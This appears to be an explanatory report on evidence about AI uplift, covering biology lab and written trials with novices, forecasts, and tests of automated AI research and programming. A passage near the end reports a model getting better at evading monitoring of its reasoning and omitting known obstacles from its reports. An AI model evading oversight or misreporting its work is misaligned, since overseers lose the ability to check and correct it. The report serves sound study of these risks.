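Only nine people finished, so two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of a group would succeed without AI, that range corresponds to between 1.6% and 17% succeeding with it.

The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer succeeded, and the result is strong evidence against an effect as large as they expected. But Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling them would raise a 6.6% success rate to 12.4%.

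After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks to measure the effect of AI more precisely. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The most likely effect of mid-2025 models was therefore a modest benefit.

Even the successful novices were far from being able to make a dangerous virus. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. The novices also did the tasks separately and didn't have to combine them into one project.

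### Why novices gained more on a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI help raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The odds ratio's 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

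Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, while the experts scored 31.0%. However, just ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Alternating cancels out differences in ability between people, but ten is a small sample for generalising about novices.

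The two trials probably had different results mainly because a novice can do well on a written test by submitting the model's answer, but in a laboratory has to use that answer to keep cells alive. On a test of routine molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI help scored 25.3%. The best model also outscored AI-assisted novices on the virology test.

One of the computer tasks suggests that AI helped partly by finding information. When Zhang and colleagues gave the novices the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, those with AI did no better than those without it (53.4% against 58.2%). The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

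*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The novices struggled in the laboratory partly because they lacked practical skill, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models also gave them bad advice. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, studied the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

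The original analysis counted 56 of the AI users as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and used those. Only 29 people used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate in the practical work was therefore 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

Better advice might have changed the result. Sixty AI users requested materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who found the right plan may also have been better at the practical work. But it means newer models could help novices more even if they teach no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer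 make several of the mistakes.

The novices may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can often give more information about an experiment from a photograph than from a beginner's description. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Still, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have helped.

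### What forecasters had predicted

The laboratory result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table gives the median forecast of how many novices would complete the core sequence:

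| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, largely because they expected so many novices to succeed without AI. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

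The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small change was reasonable, given how much the trial left uncertain. The forecasters also thought the risk depended on more than laboratory skill. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

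The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters had just seen a disappointing result, and Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

### Trials with newer models

Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but most of the evidence on newer models comes from written work. A mid-2026 survey of the research literature found 11 uplift trials in biology. Only two took place in a laboratory: Active Site's trial and a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that found no significant effect. Novices usually did better with AI on computer tasks. People with training also tended to do better with AI on written tasks, but nobody had tested them in a laboratory.

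The strongest result for trained people came from a test Anthropic ran in 2026. Plans that biologists with PhDs wrote with AI help scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for plans written with the internet alone, though even the best plans weren't fully workable.

Amazon researchers found no such gain among novices. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 139 people with little training in biology write plans, some with help from an unnamed frontier model that was not yet public. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. The researchers had decided in advance to count an improvement only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. The biology plans didn't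 meet this standard. The standard is demanding, but the model met it in one of the other three fields tested.

Newer models still make serious mistakes in planning laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), published in October, tests whether models can plan DNA assembly, a routine job in molecular biology. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, passed 27% of the 50 tasks that required a complete laboratory plan. Most of its plans were nearly right but contained an error that an experienced biologist would normally check for. It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge. Although 2026 models have stopped making some of the mistakes that misled Active Site's novices, a novice who trusted their plans would still often fail.

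### Are novices the right people to test?

Critics of the novice trials argue that the trials test the wrong group. Trained people know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit sooner. If so, AI might already have made trained attackers more dangerous by the time a trial shows that it helps novices. The critics add that some past attackers were trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

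The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could, that is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. On these numbers, novices are the greater threat unless each is at least 1,500 times less likely to succeed than an expert. This is a good reason to care about novices, but it doesn't address the critics' point about timing. Without help, a novice may well be 1,500 times less likely to succeed, and the danger from experts would then come first.

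The results of *BenchBench-Cloning* suggest why training should help. Given ten attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra produced at least one correct plan for 36 of the 50 tasks (72%). An expert who could always pick out a correct plan would therefore get one for 72% of the tasks, while a novice who picked at random would get one only about 27% of the time.

There is little direct evidence that experts gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, AI help raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a smaller study, trained biologists made slightly worse predictions with AI, partly because it misled them. Working scientists use AI heavily but seem to benefit less from it in the laboratory than in other work, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall (2026) describes in *Why AI is speeding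 up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Other people take the laboratory trial as evidence that test scores exaggerate the danger. Hong and colleagues say only that strong scores "may overestimate" how much models help with physical experiments. This seems right for mid-2025 models, since access to a model with an expert-level score was not enough to make novices capable in a laboratory. The AI group could use o3, which had scored at that level on the virology test, and still did no better on the core sequence.

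Novices may still be able to cause harm despite their inexperience. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which helped write the virology test and so has an interest in showing that scores on the test matter. The trial gives their argument some support, because 55% of novices without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to depend on skills learned from a mentor. But fewer than 7% completed the core sequence, so one basic skill was much easier to acquire than the full set.

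The trial also weakens the argument, based on the virology scores, that AI became dangerous in biology before it became useful. AI gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. The tasks were ordinary ones that laboratories pay people to do, so the result is as much evidence against AI's usefulness as against its danger.

### Models change faster than trials can test them

Four people spent over a year setting up Active Site's trial, which ran for eight weeks. Companies released four new frontier models during that time, and the trial's results appeared six months after it ended. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a trial like this. A co-author of the trial discusses this problem in a post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

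The post proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases. Each could test several models at once, and the results would help show how much to trust the quicker tests that companies run on every new model. According to the post, finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. Once researchers have recruited the participants, adding another model costs little.

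Trials with experts would be harder to run because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Trials of either kind could understate the danger, since people may take months to learn to use a new model well, and other developers may take months to build tools around it.

Testing twice a year also means some models will be in use for months before a trial covers them. In its post, METR accepts this delay when the risk of misuse is low and the company can strengthen a model's safeguards later. It urges companies to have those safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. But a company can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

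## Tests of AI research done by AI

Trials like Active Site's already lag behind new models. If AI made AI research faster, tests and safeguards would fall further behind. This is the main reason to count AI research as a dangerous capability, even though training a better model does not itself harm anyone.

A safeguard that takes a year to build has to work on models a year more advanced than those its designers had when they started. If AI doubled the pace of progress, that gap would equal two years of progress at the old pace. Faster research could also lead to other hazardous skills sooner, including hacking and work with dangerous biology.

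Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two further dangers. Rapid automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries, even if people kept control of it. And if the AI systems doing the research had dangerous goals, they could cause catastrophes themselves. The extreme case of automated research is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help.

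AI companies are deliberately working towards this skill. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI repeats its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could also work on safety. It also says it doesn't yet know how to reach recursive self-improvement safely. The weekend *Research acceleration* was published, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

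### What the test suites measure

The best-known early comparison with people is RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024. METR gave seven research engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster, to 61 human experts and to AI agents. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high.

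The agents of that time could write and test a solution quickly but gained little from extra hours, whereas people kept learning about the problem. Those agents are now two years out of date, so the result mainly shows that the time limit can determine whether agents or people do better.

Other suites test whether AI can reproduce published research. In CORE-Bench, a model gets a paper's code and data and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses AI in its own research. OpenAI's PaperBench is harder because the model doesn't get the original code and has to rebuild the experiments from the text. When OpenAI published it in April 2025, the best model scored 21%. On a few of the papers, people with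 PhDs in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours.

A more recent result comes from SecureBio's ReproBAIT, a similar exercise in which agents try to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published models' performance across six tasks, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 83% is an average level of performance, not the share of papers the agent fully reproduced.

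MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, takes its problems from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. OpenAI has since replaced the tasks that had become too easy or told it little. The revised version has 72 problems and is one of five tests that OpenAI used in September 2026 to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could speed up AI research:

| Test | Task | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
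| Research debugging | Find and fix real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Researchers fixed them in hours to days |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible | The best human solution |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small existing model in five hours | A finished version of the same model |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | A baseline program |
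| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve machine learning contest problems | Strong solutions that AI produced with extra computation |

The revised MLE-bench no longer compares models with people, so a high score on it wouldn't show that a model had reached expert level. On NanoGPT, models can be compared with the best human solution, which scores 72.38%. The score is the fraction by which the agent cuts the training time, so that solution trains about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI cautions that tuning a small training run doesn't show an ability to design and operate a frontier-scale one.

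The debugging test is the closest of the five to a researcher's daily work. GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs (78.05%). OpenAI's researchers had already fixed all of them, but nobody measured how many they could have fixed under the same conditions as the model. The model's score was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of danger.

### From 3 times to 52 times as fast

Anthropic gives each new model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It can rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again.

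In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic points out that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a speed-up of 52 times on this task doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could make frontier training 52 times faster. A person could also achieve a speed-up of more than four times. RE-Bench suggests that people gain a lot from having more than eight hours, so a researcher with several weeks might get much further.

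Speed-ups can also be erratic. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, lists the best results on another task, optimising a kernel (a small program that does heavy computation on a chip). Opus 4.5 achieved a speed-up of 252 times, the newer Opus 4.6 only 190, and Mythos Preview 399. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be worse at programming than Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in this suite, so the suite can no longer measure improvement.

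### A research project run by agents

The speed-up task has an obvious goal and a single number to improve. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a more open-ended project. Claude agents working on a problem in AI safety proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with one another.

The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured success between two fixed points. The lower one was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the upper one was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score is the share of this gap that a method recovers:

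(strong model's result under weak supervision − lower point) ÷ (upper point − lower point)

For example, if the weak supervisor got 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation, or $22.50 an hour. Two people work only about 80 hours between them in an ordinary week, and they would probably have recovered more with ten times as long. But a company can run many agents at once, so it may care more about what a result costs and when it arrives than about the total hours.

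A more serious weakness is that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method for supervising advanced AI is of little use if it works only in a small experiment. Agents that test many ideas against one score may settle on a method that suits the particular models and data in the experiment. Human researchers make this mistake too, but agents can test far more ideas and so have more chances to make it.

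People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents designed all the experiments, but they started with a question that people already considered important and could measure progress on. Finding such a question is much of the skill in research.

### Judging what is worth studying

Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and promising approaches "research taste". Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested it in *TASTE* by having models choose between proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, while *TASTE* estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time.

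The human figure shows that experts often disagree about what is promising, so a perfect score isn't a reasonable target. But the best model still scored well below the human level and was not clearly better than chance. A model that guessed on every pair would score about 60% or more roughly one time in 25, and at least one of several guessing models would do so more often. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two other newer models scored near chance. These results show no sign that taste improves as models get better at other research skills.

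*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can come up with good proposals themselves. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote over 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models often picked the same tasks and general methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

Experts also compared AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The proposals did worst on expected success, and those containing ideas that no human paper shared got the lowest ratings. The papers had an advantage, because researchers are more likely to publish ideas that have worked. Even so, the ratings suggest that most of the models' unusual ideas were unusual because they were bad, rather than because the models were original.

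Anthropic has more encouraging results for smaller decisions. It took 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude, each just before the researcher went in an unproductive direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%.

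Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor decision, so Mythos Preview's 64% win rate doesn't show that it has better judgment than the researcher. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good decision, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is more informative than either score, and suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation. Choosing a whole project may be harder to learn, since it can take months to find out whether the choice was right.

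Anthropic acknowledges that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It gives two reasons why this might not hold back automation for long. The first is that models may eventually acquire this kind of taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The second is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which requires less taste than inventing a new kind of model.

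The second reason is stronger, because it would matter even if models never acquired taste. But routine research requires judgement too, since companies don't have enough computing power to try everything. If agents produced ten times as many proposals and people couldn't tell which were good without running the experiments, computing power would limit progress more than a shortage of labour.

### How much AI speeds up research inside companies

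Company records can show whether good test scores lead to faster research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

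In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as the experienced programmers whom it slowed down did.

Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole is much lower. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic thought AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This can be true even if many employees do their own work several times faster, because the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole, which is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI did half of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 95% of it instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. As AI takes over more of the work, the speed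 of research therefore depends more on the small part that only people can do.

Checking is one such bottleneck, because Anthropic's engineers now produce more code than people can easily review. OpenAI's agents also often need help to finish their work. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

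By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for each day of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although part of the increase may come from growth in OpenAI's computing power. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

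In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### Deciding when automated research is dangerous

AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of skill meant to trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold for AI research is hard to define because no particular task marks the point where research becomes dangerous. Anthropic therefore considers whether AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Google DeepMind's framework similarly refers to progress substantially faster than in the past. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.

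This kind of threshold measures what people worry about, but nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. When Mythos Preview was more capable than the earlier trend predicted, Anthropic had to decide whether AI-assisted research was the cause. According to *RSP Evaluations*, it attributed the gains to human research. A doubling in the pace of progress is also a late warning, because a company can confirm it only after research has sped up.

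Another approach is to ask whether a model could replace a researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were already saturated, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so it surveyed its own staff.

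METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument focused on full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before it could replace researchers.

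METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of public reports, since the model's release, that the model had automated a major field of research. The lack of reports was reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but a company can't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that by August Anthropic saw signs of research speeding up and had less confidence in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, gives the rating for automated research as "low" and calls it unchanged, although the February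 rating was "very low".

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The more serious "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained fivefold increase in the pace of progress.

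OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for AI self-improvement in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra did not reach it in September, but GPT-6.2 Astra later did. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, stayed below the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has released at this level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

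GPT-6.2 Astra crossed a danger threshold for AI research in the same month that it scored below chance on the TASTE test. These results are compatible because an engineer can be an excellent assistant without choosing what the team studies. The rating means that OpenAI considers skilled assistance dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, not that GPT-6.2 Astra could run a research programme.

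The release also shows why safeguards may not keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's results show the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. People who delegate research to agents depend on accurate reports, especially when the agents produce more than anyone can check. OpenAI increased its monitoring, but Mowshowitz doubts that the precautions would be enough if they were needed.

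### Research tasks and freelance projects

On tasks with a fixed goal, AI research skill came before broad economic usefulness. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's models passed the human standard on the speed-up task, while published scores on the RLI rose only to about 4%. Later models show a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra fixed 78% of OpenAI's research bugs but did acceptable work on only 20.8% of the freelance projects. Both tests use real professional work, and many of the bugs took researchers about as long as a typical freelance project, so the gap isn't due to the research tasks being artificial or short.

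Automatic checking probably explains much of AI's early skill at these tasks, as it may for hacking. Ordinary programming can also be checked automatically, so this early skill doesn't show that hazardous work is easier for AI than harmless work. AI companies also pay researchers to do these tasks, so the skill is useful as well as dangerous.

The evidence doesn't support the same ordering for research as a whole. Models have not reached expert level at choosing what to study, which OpenAI's threshold doesn't require. When OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a released model had crossed the threshold, Fable 5.2 could already do 41.3% of the RLI's freelance projects, so even that threshold was not an especially early warning.

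## Programming, where useful and hazardous skill rose together

Programming is the strongest counterexample to the claim that dangerous capabilities come first. It is one of the most valuable uses of AI, and both hacking and AI research depend on it. AI tools were raising programmers' output years before any model could complete an expert-level hacking task. Since late 2024, AI's programming and hacking skills have improved at almost the same rate.

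### How METR measures programming skill

The best-known measure of AI's programming skill is METR's software time horizon. Like AISI's cyber time horizon, it measures the length of a task by how long the task takes humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they could, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

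GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance on every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon grew quickly over the following nine months. The figures for the later models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results:

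| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two figures are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks and the model could already do most of the tasks in the set. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, still took the result as a sign of fast progress. In January 2026 she had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

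METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR estimated most of the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them, so "a week" is a rough figure.

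### Programming and hacking improved at the same rate

AISI used METR's data to calculate how fast the software horizon was growing at an 80% success rate, the same threshold it uses for the cyber horizon. The software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, excluding Mythos Preview, and the cyber horizon every 4.7 months over about the same period. At these rates, the software horizon would grow 7.2-fold in a year and the cyber horizon 5.9-fold. This difference is too small to show that programming improved faster, because excluding a single model could lower the cyber estimate to 4.1 months.

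Programming and cyber skills were also at similar levels, whereas equal growth rates alone would have allowed one to stay years ahead of the other. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems of late 2025 could do software tasks of about 25 minutes with 80% success, while AISI put Sonnet 4.5's cyber horizon at 16 minutes. At either growth rate, this gap puts programming about three months ahead. But the two figures may come from different models, and AISI's token limit shortens its measured horizons.

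The growth rates are more reliable than the levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would be more than enough to reverse the order of the 16-minute and 25-minute figures. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that the growth rate is distorted because METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

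Some of the similarity in growth rates comes from overlap between the tests. METR's software tasks include cybersecurity, and AISI's hacking tasks require a model to understand code. AISI describes software engineering as "related to cyber, but broader". This overlap makes the matching growth rates less surprising, but it would be hard to design a realistic hacking test that didn't require programming skill.

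### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Anthropic called the model's hacking skill "a downstream consequence" of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It added that the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting and repairing flaws.

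It is plausible that the two skills rose together, because they involve such similar work. Finding a flaw requires working out what a program will do in situations its author didn't think of, as does tracking down an ordinary bug. Building an exploit requires writing code, running it, finding out why it failed and trying again. A model that can do this for hours without losing track of the goal will be better at both kinds of work.

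If Anthropic is right, a company can't keep a model from becoming good at hacking just by leaving hacking out of its training. The company might be able to remove the skill afterwards, but the model would probably become worse at finding and fixing security flaws, which is part of a programmer's job. The alternative is to control who uses the skill and for what, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Filters on public models are harder to get right, because a developer who asks a model to check their own code for flaws may send the same request as an attacker who has copied someone else's code.

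A model trained on code and technical writing will have seen plenty about security, because programmers write a great deal about security flaws and how to fix them. Anthropic's statement therefore implies only that a model can become a very good hacker without deliberate practice at hacking. Outsiders can't check even that, since Anthropic doesn't publish its training data.

It is also unclear whether the two skills improved by the same amount. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests. If a general improvement in coding caused this, the model's programming skill should have jumped too. METR's tasks were too easy to show whether it did.

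### More code, but not as much more software

Test scores are only part of the case for usefulness. Two studies from 2026 examined what programmers produced when they used AI at work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it makes the change part of the program. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

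The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked slightly more days, but that explains at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality. Slower damage would be harder to see, especially because the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, with AI reviewers taking over much of the work.

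AI may not have caused the whole 2.09-fold increase in output. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The true figure could be anywhere up to 2.09, because better models and AI reviewers may have helped everyone at once, and the adjustment would remove those gains. The developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more. In code from before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

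The company was an unusually good place for AI to succeed, with many new projects and no limit on spending. Its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of about $10,000 a year, which suggests that the company found the tool valuable. But spending rose about 20-fold while the number of pull requests rose about 1.7-fold, so the company spent far more on AI for each pull request than before.

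Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, took a wider view, with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work on their own. The table shows how developers' output changed once they used all three:

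| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the finished versions people can install, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity and equal weights in the standard formula for combining two inputs, doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

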